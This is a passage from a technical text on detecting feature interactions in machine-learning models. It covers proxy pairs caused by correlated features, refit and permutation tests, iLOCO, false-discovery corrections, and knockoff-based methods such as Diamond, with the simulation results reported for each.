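instead of x₁x₂. The pair x₃ and x₂ then interacts in the model, at a seventh of the strength of the true pair. It is a proxy pair, and no change of detector will remove it, because the model really does use x₃ in this way.

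The mistake reduces accuracy very little. If the features have a variance of 1 and x₂ is independent of the others, the mistake adds an average of 0.2/64, or about 0.003, to the squared error, while the variance of the interaction is 1. A learning algorithm can therefore reduce its error only slightly by avoiding the mistake.

With unlimited data and a model that can represent x₁x₂ exactly, the best weight for the proxy x₃ would be zero. Tree ensembles still tend to use x₃ because a split on it can reduce the error almost as much as another split on x₁, as in the curve fitting described earlier. A neural network can vary smoothly with x₁, so using x₃ reduces its error less.

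### Curves that look like interactions

The third source of false interactions is a main effect that the model fits badly. Let the outcome be x₁², and let x₁ and x₃ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The model has a straight line for each feature and a term for their product, but no curves. The product can stand in for the missing curve because

x₁x₃ = ½[x₁² + x₃² − (x₁ − x₃)²]

and the last square is usually small, since x₁ − x₃ has a variance of only 0.2. The covariance of x₁² and x₁x₃ is 1.8, and the variance of the product is 1.81. The best coefficient for the product is therefore 1.8/1.81, or 0.99, and the straight lines get coefficients of zero. This model explains 1.8²/(2 × 1.81), or 90%, of the variance of the outcome.

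Summaries of the model now misrepresent the data, in which the outcome depends only on x₁. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat because x₃ averages zero, and H² for the pair is 1. If the features were independent, the covariance would be zero and the model would give the product no weight.

Few people would fit a model this crude, but heavy smoothing, wide bins or too few trees can cause a milder version of the same problem. If a model captures only 80% of the curve, 0.2x₁² is left over, and a product term with a coefficient of about 0.2 will fit most of it. The obvious test is to fit a flexible curve for each feature first, then check whether adding the product still improves predictions on held-out rows.

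Correlated inputs can also hide a real interaction. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, the slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. When x₁ and x₃ are almost equal, this effect is nearly the same as 3|x₁|, so a model could fit it as a V-shaped main effect of x₁, and a detector would then find no interaction.

### Two experiments with correlated copies

Gao and Sun tested eight combinations of method and model on artificial data in which some features have copies that correlate with the originals at 0.9. In one design, three features have main effects, two of them have copies, and no features interact. In the other, x₁ and x₂ interact, each has a copy, and there are small main effects. Any pair that contains a copy counts as a false interaction. Each data set has 20,000 rows, and the results below are for 50 features and 20 repetitions.

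The false discovery proportion is the share of reported interactions that are false. The table also includes results for similar designs with independent features, because some methods do badly even without correlation. LENS, Gao and Sun's own method, keeps a pair only if a second model, trained on other rows, reproduces the pair's pattern strongly enough. The two versions of iLOCO compare the accuracy lost by leaving out each feature separately with the accuracy lost by leaving out both.

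| Method and model | No interactions, independent: runs with a false pair | No interactions, copies: runs with a false pair | Interactions, independent: false proportion | Interaction, copies: false proportion | Interaction, copies: true pair found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.67 | 100% |
| LENS, network | 0% | 15% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Diamond, boosted trees | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 55% |
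| Diamond, network | 65% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 20% |
| H² with refits, boosted trees | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 100% |
| iLOCO-Split, boosted trees | 45% | 15% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 85% |
| iLOCO-MP, trees | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| FAST, boosted additive model | 30% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 100% |

Correlation explains little of the poor H² and iLOCO results, because they are almost as bad with independent features. On average, H² reported 87 pairs and iLOCO-MP reported 589 when only one pair truly interacted. The paired designs also use different formulas, so small differences between columns mean little, and FAST's apparent improvement is not evidence that correlation helps it.

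The clearest change is for LENS with boosted trees, whose false proportion rises from 0.01 to 0.67. In 19 of the 20 runs, it returned the true pair and two proxy pairs. Both models had learned the proxy pairs, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so using a second model did not prevent these errors. Diamond has a false proportion of only 0.12 with the network, but it missed the true pair in 80% of the runs, and an empty list counts as having no false pairs.

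With the network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across the three numbers of features that Gao and Sun tried. The network may still have had proxies, because LENS ignores interactions whose reproduced strength is below 2% of the spread of the predictions. When Gao and Sun lowered this limit to 1%, the network's false proportion rose from 0.03 to 0.36. On the design without interactions, with ten features and the lower limit, the network produced a false pair in 90% of runs with copies, compared with 5% of runs on the independent design. Correlation seems to have created many weak interactions in the network that the usual limit hides.

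Raising the limit to 10% of the spread removes proxies from the boosted trees' results and lowers their false proportion to 0.03. But on the ten standard test functions, the same limit rejects 84% of the true interactions with a strength of at least 2%. No rule based on strength can distinguish a true interaction from a proxy that is equally weak.

These figures come from the paper that proposes LENS, and the designs were chosen for that paper. The result for boosted trees is easier to believe because it is unfavorable to LENS.

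### Whether a proxy pair is a false finding

Gao and Sun count proxies as errors in their table because the formula that produced the data doesn't contain them. In the text, however, they say that a test of the model's interactions should report them. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first is about the formula and the second is about the model.

Suppose a lender's applicants default more often on large loans if their income is low, and an applicant's income is correlated with the average income of their postcode. A model might then assign part of the interaction between income and loan size to the postcode's average income and loan size. Two applicants with the same income would receive different penalties for the same large loan because of where they live. An auditor who dismissed the postcode interaction as a proxy would miss this difference, but the interaction is not evidence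 that postcodes change the risk of large loans.

The defence is weaker for interactions that exist only in regions with no training data. They are also true of the model, but they don't affect anyone whose data resemble the training rows. They matter if the population changes or if someone can deliberately choose unusual inputs.

With real data, the true formula is unknown, and even the stronger pair may be a proxy for something the data set doesn't include. It is fair to report that loan size interacts with income or something closely correlated with income, and that the fitted model uses both income and postcode.

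### Remedies and their costs

Accumulated local effects avoid most of the extrapolation by moving each row only a short distance. Using these effects, GADGET found the right feature to split on and approximately the right split point in Herbinger and colleagues' correlated example. SAILS also uses them, and it did not flag the correlated but irrelevant feature when Heiß and colleagues applied it to a known formula. When both features have only two values, small steps are impossible because one cell contains all four combinations. Small steps also don't remove false interactions that the model contains in regions with data. For example, in ⅞x₁x₂ + ⅛x₃x₂, the effect of x₂ changes with x₃ however short the step.

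**Conditional sampling** combines a feature's value only with rows where that value is plausible, rather than with every row. Inglis and colleagues describe two versions for permutation importance. One shuffles values within the groups of rows that a forest's splits create, and the other builds such groups for any model. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a conditional measure, a version of knockoffs and a restricted ALE design, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Conditional sampling requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to get with many features.

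A conditional joint-effect surface can show interactions that are not in the model. Suppose a model prices plots of land by area alone, and the data include each plot's length, width and area. A plot's area is its length times its width, so the conditional surface would show a strong interaction between length and width, although the model uses neither.

Hooker's *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions* (2004) applied the functional ANOVA to black-box models. According to Herbinger and colleagues' REPID paper, his method searches efficiently for interactions of any order and draws them as a network, but the network doesn't show their strength. The method assumes that the features are independent. His *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007) relaxes this assumption by weighting each part of the input space, for example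 by how often inputs fall there.

Under the new rule, the interaction between two features must average zero among rows that share the same value of either feature. The earlier example, x₁x₃ with a correlation of 0.9, breaks this rule because x₃ averages 0.9x₁ among rows with the same x₁, so the product averages 0.9x₁². Satisfying the rule requires moving 0.497x₁² and 0.497x₃², along with a constant, into the main effects. The remaining interaction has only 1.1% of the product's variance, compared with 100% if the features were independent.

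This nearly eliminates the false interaction in the example with the badly fitted curve, although it splits the curve between x₁ and x₃ even though all of it belongs to x₁. But it shrinks a genuine product of two correlated features just as much. For most people, the product and the two curves give nearly the same prediction, but the predictions differ greatly for someone with a high x₁ and a low x₃. The method also needs an estimate of the joint distribution. It doesn't remove proxy pairs either. If x₂ is independent of the other features, x₃x₂ already satisfies the rule and stays an interaction.

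**Grouping** x₁ and x₃ into one feature removes the need to decide which of them interacts with x₂. Taking both values from the same real row when computing the joint-effect surface ensures that they always form a realistic combination. In Gao and Sun's design with an interaction, grouping each feature with its copy would merge the true pair and its three possible proxies into a single correct finding. A false product of x₁ and x₃ would become part of the group's main effect. However, the result doesn't identify which member of the group is responsible, and it hides any real interaction inside the group. Someone also has to decide how strong a correlation justifies a group.

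**Refitting without one feature.** Hooker, Mentch and Zhou write in their subtitle that measuring importance requires "at least one more model". They show that when one drops a feature from a linear regression and refits, each remaining coefficient changes by the dropped coefficient times the remaining feature's weight in predicting the dropped feature. This substitution of remaining features for a dropped one also helps to identify proxies. If the true interaction is x₁x₂, dropping x₃ should leave accuracy almost unchanged and restore the full strength of the true pair, while dropping x₁ should reduce accuracy. The best substitute, 0.9x₃x₂, explains 81% of the interaction's variance, and the unexplained 0.19 is three times the noise variance in Gao and Sun's data. If the correlation between x₁ and x₃ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the unexplained variance would be 0.02, a third of the noise variance,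 and the test would need far more rows.

Refitting requires the training data and can take many runs when several features are correlated. It is also more useful for the economist's question than for the auditor's, because the refitted model isn't the one the lender uses.

### Checking whether a flagged region contains data

Before acting on a high-scoring pair, it is worth finding out where its score comes from:

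1. Subtract both main effects from the joint-effect surface and find the cells that contribute most to the interaction energy.
2. Plot the data rows over the surface and count them in those cells.
3. Fit an additive table to the surface again, this time weighting each cell by its number of rows, and measure what remains with the same weights.
4. In cells with enough rows, compare the model's pattern with the average outcomes.

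In the table of four models, step 3 reduces every interaction to zero, because an additive table can always match the two occupied cells. For the product of two features with a correlation of 0.9, step 3 leaves about 1% of the original variation. A large drop means the interaction can't be distinguished from main effects in the data, but the model may still contain it.

The *vivid* package by Inglis and colleagues helps with step 2. It draws scatterplots beside the surfaces and can hide everything outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. This removes the empty corners around a diagonal band, but not all gaps. If x₃ is close to x₁², the points form a U, and the hull includes the empty space inside it. The surfaces can also be unreliable in regions with only a few rows. In Inglis and colleagues' cervical cancer model, the predicted risk rises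 steeply after age 43, where the scatterplots show few patients.

The strongest interaction in Gao and Sun's motor insurance model passes the check. It is between vehicle age and brand, and most of its energy comes from one cell, new cars of brand B12. The two features are clearly dependent, but because B12 accounts for 64% of the new cars, this cell has plenty of data. The model predicts a claim rate there 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give, and the raw records support this. New B12 cars have 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

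A plot of two features can't show every unrealistic input. A height of 180 cm and a weight of 75 kg are a common combination, but partial dependence also assigns these values to the row of a three-year-old. Averaging only over rows whose other features fit the pair avoids this, but introduces the problems with conditional sampling. It is quicker to measure how far each altered row is from the nearest real row, then check whether the interaction persists without the most distant rows.

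## Testing interactions by refitting the model

A model can learn an interaction from noise in the training sample, even in a region with plenty of data. A ranking isn't enough to detect this, because some pair always comes first, even if the data contain no interactions. Judging a score requires a null distribution, which is the spread of scores the detector gives when there is no interaction. Like the cutoff for H, this distribution depends on the data and the learning algorithm, so it can't come from a published table. The usual solution is to retrain the model, either on data without interactions or with the interaction ruled out, and compare the results.

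### Refitting on simulated additive data

Friedman and Popescu estimate the null distribution with a variant of the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new outcomes from a fitted model:

1. Fit an additive model to the training data, for example with trees that have only two leaves.
2. Compute its residuals, shuffle them among the rows, and add them to the additive model's predictions. The results are the new outcomes.
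3. Train the full model on these outcomes, with exactly the same procedure and settings as the original.
4. Compute every interaction score on the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times.

For an outcome with two classes, step 2 instead draws each row's outcome at random, using the probability that the additive model predicts for that row.

A pair's rank p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1), where B is the number of refits and r is the number in which the pair scores at least as high as in the original model. If the pair's original score is higher than its score in all 99 refits, its p-value is 1/100. Friedman and Popescu's artificial example used ten simulated data sets. That is enough to estimate an average score, but the smallest p-value it can give is 1/11, or about 0.09.

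The null hypothesis is that the target function, the best possible prediction from the features, contains no interactions. This hypothesis is about the process behind the data because nearly every pair of features in a trained model interacts slightly, which would make a null hypothesis about the fitted model pointless. As Fokkema explains, the question is whether the score differs significantly from the scores that models produce when interactions are known to be absent.

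The simulated data keep the original features, including their correlations. If the model tends to fit a curved effect of x₁ partly with the product of x₁ and a correlated feature x₃, it will also do so in the refits, and the test will treat a score of that size as normal. The test doesn't account for proxy pairs in this way, because they arise only when there is a true interaction, and the simulated data have none.

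The null hypothesis also excludes every interaction, not just the one being tested. If some pairs interact, the additive model's residuals contain those interactions, and shuffling turns them into noise. In one of Gao and Sun's designs, the outcome contains 1.5x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.75x₅x₆, main effects of three other features, and noise with a variance of 0.0625. The three interactions have a combined variance of 3.8, so even a perfect additive fit would leave residuals with 62 times the variance of the true noise. Models refitted to such noisy outcomes learn larger accidental interactions, so a test based on interaction energy could miss weak true ones.

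The procedure works with any kind of model, but an auditor who can only query the finished model cannot use it or any other test that requires retraining.

### Shuffling the outcome

GADGET's permutation test is simpler. Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes among the rows, retrain the model, and measure how much each feature's local effects vary between rows. Repeating this gives a null distribution for each feature. The null hypothesis is that interactions don't cause the feature's effect to vary, so the test shows whether a feature interacts with any others but not which ones. Like the parametric bootstrap, it uses the learning algorithm to test the data.

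Shuffling the outcome removes main effects as well as interactions, because no feature has any effect on a shuffled outcome. Herbinger and colleagues intend the refits to account for false interactions due to correlation, since the features keep their joint distribution. The refits do account for accidental patterns in noise. But a model can also fit part of a curved main effect as a false interaction. Shuffling removes the curve, so the null distribution doesn't include this error and the test may report it as a real interaction. Shuffling also turns all of the outcome's variation into noise, which makes the accidental interactions larger and the test stricter. It's hard to know in advance which problem will have the larger effect. Simulating from an additive model avoids the first and reduces the second.

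Herbinger and colleagues considered shuffling the feature of interest instead of the outcome. They rejected this because it breaks the feature's correlations with the other features and takes more computation. Shuffling the outcome needs only one set of refits for all the features.

### Ruling out one interaction

In 2008, Sorokina and colleagues used Additive Groves, a kind of tree ensemble, to detect interactions. Their method leaves the data unchanged and compares an unrestricted ensemble with one that can't contain the interaction being tested. The null hypothesis is that the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. This hypothesis is about the data, to the extent that the ensemble can learn them. Herbinger and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic rather than a formal test.

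The comparison handles proxy pairs well, for the same reason that refitting without one feature does. In the earlier example, where the outcome is x₁x₂ plus noise and x₃ is an imperfect copy of x₁ (correlation 0.9), forbidding the proxy interaction between x₃ and x₂ does not increase the model's error, so the method should not report it. Forbidding the interaction between x₁ and x₂ does increase the error, but only by 19% of the increase there would be without x₃.

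Formal tests also exist for particular models. Herbinger and colleagues mention one by Loh (2002) for two-way interactions and one by Mentch and Hooker (2017) for tree-based methods such as random forests, which tests the null hypothesis that the structure is additive. Welchowski and Edelmann's *Interaction difference hypothesis test for prediction models* (2024) proposes a more recent test, and Gao and Sun cite it among the papers that found H² unreliable.

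### Leaving out the features with iLOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, compare the errors of four models. One uses all the features, one leaves out x₁, one leaves out x₂, and one leaves out both. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₁₂ be the amounts by which the last three errors exceed the first. The score is

iLOCO₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

If two independent features have only separate effects, the drop in performance from leaving out both equals the sum of the drops from leaving out each one, and the score is zero. If they interact, leaving out either one destroys the interaction, so the sum of the separate drops includes the interaction's contribution twice, while the joint drop includes it once.

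In the small table with one changed cell, the best prediction without x₁ is the column mean, with a mean squared error of 111. Without x₂ it is the row mean, with an error of 367, and without both it is the overall mean, with an error of 389. The score is 111 + 367 − 389 = 89, which equals the interaction energy. The score can also detect interactions that cancel on the joint-effect surface. For x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that are −1 or 1 equally often, leaving out any one or two features raises the error from 0 to 1, so every pair scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

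Correlation between features lowers the score. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical and both useful, each can replace the other, so the separate losses are small but the joint loss is large, and the score is negative. Little and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a negative score identifies features that matter but are correlated. But a real interaction can also produce a negative score. If the outcome is x₁x₂ and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the ideal separate losses are 0.19 each and the joint loss is 1.81, so the score is −1.43.

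Little and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the score, each with a confidence interval:

- **iLOCO-Split** trains the models on one part of the data and computes the score for each row of the other part. With 50 features, it needs 1,276 models to test all the pairs.
- **iLOCO-MP** trains many small models on random subsets of rows and features, called minipatches. To leave out a feature, it averages only the models that never used it, so no further training is necessary.

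They prove that both intervals contain their target with the stated probability as the number of rows grows. For iLOCO-Split, the proof assumes independent rows and scores without extreme outliers. For iLOCO-MP, it also assumes that the error changes at most in proportion to the change in the prediction, that differences between the predictions of models from different minipatches are bounded, that there are enough minipatches, and that the number of rows in each minipatch grows more slowly than the square root of the total number of rows.

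These guarantees don't require an accurate model, but they concern the trained models' errors rather than whether the features interact in the data. For iLOCO-Split, the null hypothesis is that the contrast between the expected errors of these four trained models is zero. For iLOCO-MP, the null hypothesis is the same, but for averages of minipatch models trained on all the data.

In their own simulations, Little and colleagues used random forests, neural networks and a kernel method on data with ten independent features and 500 rows in the basic set-up. Both versions ranked the chosen interacting pair first among all pairs more often than existing methods did. When that pair had no interaction, iLOCO-MP was the least likely to rank it first. These results don't show how many pairs would pass a test.

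### Correcting for many tests

Testing 1,225 pairs at a level of 0.05 would give about 61 false findings on average if no features interacted. The usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k pairs. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 0.05 if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain positive ways.

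We can rarely be sure that tests of feature pairs meet this condition, because the tests share features, rows and refits. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence but divides each cutoff by c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For example, suppose five tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.7. The Benjamini–Hochberg cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so that procedure reports three findings. The Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoffs start at 0.0044, 0.0088 and 0.0131, so it reports only one.

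For 1,225 pairs, c is 7.69. To keep three pairs, Benjamini–Yekutieli needs p-values of at most

0.05 × 3 / (1,225 × 7.69) = 0.000016

With B refits, a rank p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so the test needs about 63,000 refits to reach its significance threshold. Gao and Sun measured seven seconds per refit for a model with 50 features. At that rate, the refits would take about five days on one graphics processor. The table gives the minimum number of refits in several cases.

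| Tests | Findings to keep | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,225 pairs (50 features) | 1 | 24,500 | 188,000 |
| 1,225 pairs (50 features) | 3 | 8,200 | 63,000 |
| 1,225 pairs (50 features) | 30 | 820 | 6,300 |
| 50 single features | 3 | 330 | 1,500 |
| 36 pairs (9 features) | 3 | 240 | 1,000 |

The test needs the most refits when few pairs interact, which is also when a reliable test is most useful. Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if each interacting pair scores higher in the original model than in every refit.

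### What happened without enough refits

Gao and Sun ran the parametric bootstrap for H² with 100 refits and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to the rank p-values. This procedure kept no pair in any of 440 runs, and it could not have kept one whatever the data. With 1,225 pairs, the most lenient cutoff, which applies only if every pair passes, is 0.05/7.69 (0.0065), but 100 refits cannot produce a p-value below 1/101 (0.0099).

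They then replaced the ranks with a normal approximation, which calculates the p-value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the refit scores. This p-value can be arbitrarily small. The next table shows the average number of pairs each method returned on the design with three true pairs, with the average share that were false in brackets.

| Method | 45 pairs | 435 pairs | 1,225 pairs |
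|---|---|---|---|
| H², rank p-values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H², normal approximation | 3.5 (11%) | 37 (91%) | 74 (96%) |
| iLOCO-Split | 15 (76%) | 119 (92%) | 399 (98%) |
| iLOCO-MP | 13 (77%) | 206 (99%) | 488 (99%) |

The last three methods found all three true pairs in every run but buried them among false ones.

The normal approximation failed because of the shape of the null distribution. For two irrelevant features, H² divides one tiny energy by another, so it is high in some refits and low in others. Suppose it is 0.02 in 95 of 100 refits and 0.9 in the other five (invented numbers). The mean is 0.064 and the standard deviation is 0.19. If the original model also gives 0.9, the score is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal p-value is about 0.000007, low enough for the pair to count as an interaction. The rank p-value, which doesn't assume normality, is 6/101, or about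 0.06. With 50 features, 41 are irrelevant and form 820 pairs, so if 5% of those pairs scored this high by chance, the test would report about 41 false interactions.

The results fit this explanation. Of the false pairs that H² returned with 50 features, 83% joined two irrelevant features. With ten features, only one is irrelevant, so no such pair exists, and the list was nearly correct. Friedman and Popescu never proposed the normal approximation, so its failure isn't evidence against their bootstrap. Gao and Sun are also promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the calculation showing that they had to choose between an empty list and an approximation.

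The normal p-values in iLOCO are part of its published procedure, and they fail for a different reason. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are irrelevant, and the four models have expected errors of 0.0700 with all features, 0.0707 without x₁, 0.0704 without x₂ and 0.0705 without both. These errors differ only because training is sensitive to small changes, but the iLOCO score is still 0.0006. If the scores of single rows have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error is 0.001 with 100 test rows, too large to detect the score. With 10,000 rows it is 0.0001, which puts the score six standard errors above zero. The confidence interval is correct in both cases, because it estimates the contrast between these four fitted models, which is 0.0006. Adding test rows therefore only makes it easier to mistake a difference between fits for an interaction.

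Gao and Sun found that 67% of iLOCO-Split's false pairs joined two irrelevant features. On data with 50 features and only main effects, it returned no pairs in 55% of runs and an average of nine pairs across all runs, compared with an average of 399 on the design with three interactions. Separate fits presumably differ more when there are interactions to learn. Training each of the four models several times and averaging their errors should reduce the number of false pairs, but it multiplies the computation.

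The target of iLOCO-MP is nonzero for additive functions. Gao and Sun's minipatches each contained ten of the 50 features, so each feature appeared in 20% of the models, and the average prediction understated its effect. Every other feature appears in 20.4% of the models without x₁ and in 20.8% of those without either x₁ or x₂. The understatement therefore shrinks slightly with each feature left out, and the four errors don't quite cancel. Using 100,000 minipatches instead of 10,000 did not shorten the lists, because it only estimates the same nonzero target more precisely.

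Their minipatches also contained 20% of the 20,000 rows, or 4,000, which is far more than the square root of 20,000, about 141. No single sample size can violate a condition about growth, but these are hardly the settings Little and colleagues had in mind for their proof. However, smaller minipatches would not remove the mismatch in how often features appear.

The refit methods did somewhat better on the ten standard test functions, which Gao and Sun extended to 30 features. H² with the normal approximation found 96% of the true pairs, but 72% of the pairs it reported were false. iLOCO-Split found 60% of the true pairs, and 67% of the pairs it reported were false. iLOCO-MP found 30% of the true pairs, and 99% of the pairs it reported were false.

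### Using fewer refits

A few hundred refits can be enough if there are fewer tests to run. Testing single features first, with the total H-statistic, reduces 1,225 pairwise tests to 50. For a model with nine features, testing all 36 pairs is feasible.

Another option is to record only the largest interaction energy among all pairs in each refit on simulated additive data. A pair passes if its energy in the original model exceeds at least 95% of these maxima. Each maximum already covers all 1,225 pairs, so no further correction is necessary. If the data contain no interactions, the chance of reporting even one false pair is about 5%. At Gao and Sun's speed, 99 refits take about 12 minutes. The method would not work with H², because the largest H² among hundreds of irrelevant pairs is likely to be high in every refit.

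A single threshold for all pairs can miss a weaker true interaction, because the threshold is set by other features with strong main effects, which tend to produce larger accidental interactions. Gao and Sun's comparison does not include the single-threshold version, so its error rate on their designs is unknown.

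## Controlling the share of false interactions with knockoffs or a second model

Refit tests retrain the model hundreds or thousands of times to estimate how high a pair can score by chance. Two newer methods need far less training. Diamond, by Chen and colleagues, trains one model on both real and artificial features, then uses the artificial features' scores to estimate how many of the interactions found among real features are false. LENS, by Gao and Sun, trains two models on separate rows and keeps the interactions found in both.

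### What a knockoff has to copy

The simplest artificial feature is a real column with its values shuffled, but this works badly if features are correlated. Suppose x₁ has no effect on the outcome but resembles x₂, which does. A model may give x₁ some weight because of this resemblance. A shuffled copy of x₁ doesn't resemble x₂ and gets no weight, so x₁ looks important by comparison. Knockoffs avoid this by meeting two conditions:

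- Swapping any of the features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The knockoff of x₁ therefore has the same correlation with x₂ as x₁ does.
- Given the real features, the knockoffs are independent of the outcome. Building them without looking at the outcome ensures this.

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score higher or lower in importance than its knockoff. Suppose 20 features score higher than their knockoffs by at least some margin, and three score lower by at least the same margin. Then about three of the 20 are probably false findings. The standard rule adds one to the count of three as a precaution, which gives an estimated false share of 4/20, or 20%.

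Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended them to outcomes that depend on the features in any way, and the extended method made twice as many discoveries in British data on Crohn's disease as the original analysis. However, the user must know the joint distribution of the features. In *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), Barber, Candès and Samworth prove that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the errors in estimating each feature's distribution given the others, so a good estimate of these distributions is enough.

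Strong correlation makes knockoffs less useful even when the features' distribution is known exactly. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, their knockoffs must have an average correlation of at least 0.8 with the originals. A model can then use a knockoff almost as well as the real feature, so comparing the two reveals little.

### How Diamond sets its cutoff

Diamond extends the comparison from single features to pairs:

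1. Generate a knockoff for each of the p features.
2. Train one model on all 2p columns.
3. Score every pair of columns, except each feature with its own knockoff. With 30 features, this gives 435 pairs of real features, 870 mixed pairs and 435 pairs of knockoffs.
4. Remove the part of each score that comes from the importance of the two columns individually.
5. Lower the cutoff as far as the estimated share of false pairs allows.

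The scores in step 3 can come from any existing detector. Chen and colleagues use Shapley interaction values for boosted trees and a measure based on second derivatives for neural networks.

Step 5 uses a counting argument from mass spectrometry, where researchers add decoy sequences to a protein database to see how often their software reports false links. An irrelevant feature should score high about as often as a knockoff does. So for each false pair of two irrelevant features above the cutoff, we expect three pairs above it in which a knockoff replaces the first feature, the second, or both. For each false pair of one relevant and one irrelevant feature, we expect one pair in which a knockoff replaces the irrelevant feature.

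Let K be the number of pairs above the cutoff that contain at least one knockoff, and KK the number that contain two. KK estimates the number of false pairs made of two irrelevant features. Knockoff versions of such pairs account for 3KK of the K pairs, so the remaining K − 3KK estimate the number of false pairs with one relevant feature. Adding the two estimates gives K − 2KK false pairs. Diamond divides this by the number of real pairs above the cutoff to estimate the share that are false, and chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps this share within the target.

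Here is an invented ranking, from the highest score to the lowest.

| Rank | Pair | Real pairs so far | Estimated false pairs | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five pairs of real features | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | x₁ and the knockoff of x₈ | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | x₄ and x₉ | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | x₂ and the knockoff of x₆ | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 9 | x₅ and the knockoff of x₃ | 6 | 3 | 50% |
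| 10 | x₅ and x₈ | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 11 | The knockoffs of x₁ and x₉ | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 12 | x₇ and the knockoff of x₄ | 7 | 3 | 43% |

With a target of 20%, the cutoff falls just after rank 7, and Diamond reports the six real pairs above it. The pair at rank 11 consists of two knockoffs and lowers the estimate from three false pairs to two, which shows that the formula is unstable when the counts are small.

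Chen and colleagues derive this rule but don't prove that it keeps the false discovery rate below the target, and it has two gaps. First, unlike the rule for single features, it doesn't add one to the estimated number of false discoveries. If the top pair consists of two real features, the estimated false share is therefore 0/1, and Diamond reports at least that pair however strict the target. When the data contain no interactions and all pairs are equally likely to rank first, this happens a quarter of the time, because a quarter of the pairs consist of two real features. The false discovery rate is then at least 25%, even with a target of 20%. Second, the derivation leaves out false pairs made up of two relevant features that don't interact. No knockoff pair corresponds to them, so the method depends on step 4 to give them low scores.

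### Why raw interaction scores break the guarantee

The cutoff is reliable only if pairs of real features that don't interact have similar scores to knockoff pairs. Raw scores from existing detectors don't meet this condition because individually important features tend to score high together even without interacting. Knockoffs have no effects of their own, so knockoff pairs rarely score as high, and counting them underestimates the number of false interactions. When Chen and colleagues plotted the raw scores for the test function F₁, the real pairs and the knockoff pairs had clearly different distributions.

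DeepROCK, Diamond's predecessor, corrects for this by division. For two irrelevant features, this means dividing one tiny number by another, which is the same weakness that H² has. Diamond subtracts instead. It models the raw score of columns i and j as

eᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + gᵢ(eᵢ) + gⱼ(eⱼ) + bias + noise

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the importances of the individual columns, gᵢ and gⱼ are smooth curves, and the bias depends on which columns are in the pair but not on the predictions. Diamond fits everything except sᵢⱼ by regression over all the pairs and takes the residual as the interaction score. This works because most pairs don't interact, so the fitted curves mainly describe what individual importance contributes.

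Suppose one pair has a raw score of 5.0, and the regression predicts 4.8 from the importance of its features. Another pair has a raw score of 2.0 and a predicted score of 0.5. The residuals are 0.2 and 1.5, so the second pair now ranks first.

### Simulations with known interactions

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on F₁ to F₁₀, with 20 irrelevant features added to the original ten. Each data set had 20,000 rows, half for training. Over 20 repetitions per function, the average false discovery rate stayed within the 20% target for every kind of model. These included boosted trees, several neural networks and factorisation machines, which learn a coefficient for each pair. Without step 4, the rate exceeded the target. A standard network and a transformer designed for tables found the most true pairs. A convolutional network, which is a poor choice for tabular data, found fewer but still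 met the target.

Three alternatives failed to control the false discovery rate. Two applied the Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to permutation p-values. The third computed a false discovery rate for each feature and gave each pair the higher of its two features' rates, which treats any two important features as an interaction.

Diamond also met the target with four knockoff generators, and even when Chen and colleagues replaced the knockoffs with shuffled columns. They take the last result as evidence that Diamond tolerates invalid knockoffs. However, the features in these simulations are independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature meets both conditions for a knockoff almost exactly. The experiment therefore doesn't test Diamond on correlated features with bad knockoffs, which is the situation that matters in practice.

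### Diamond's biomedical findings

Diamond is meant mainly for choosing candidates for laboratory experiments. Yang Lu, who helped develop it, says in UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* that biologists might have the budget to test ten interactions, but not 100 or 1,000. The false discovery rate applies to the whole list, although the article describes it as the odds that an interaction is wrong. If a method meets a target of 20%, a list of ten pairs will typically contain up to two false ones, and pairs near the cutoff are more likely to be false than those at the top.

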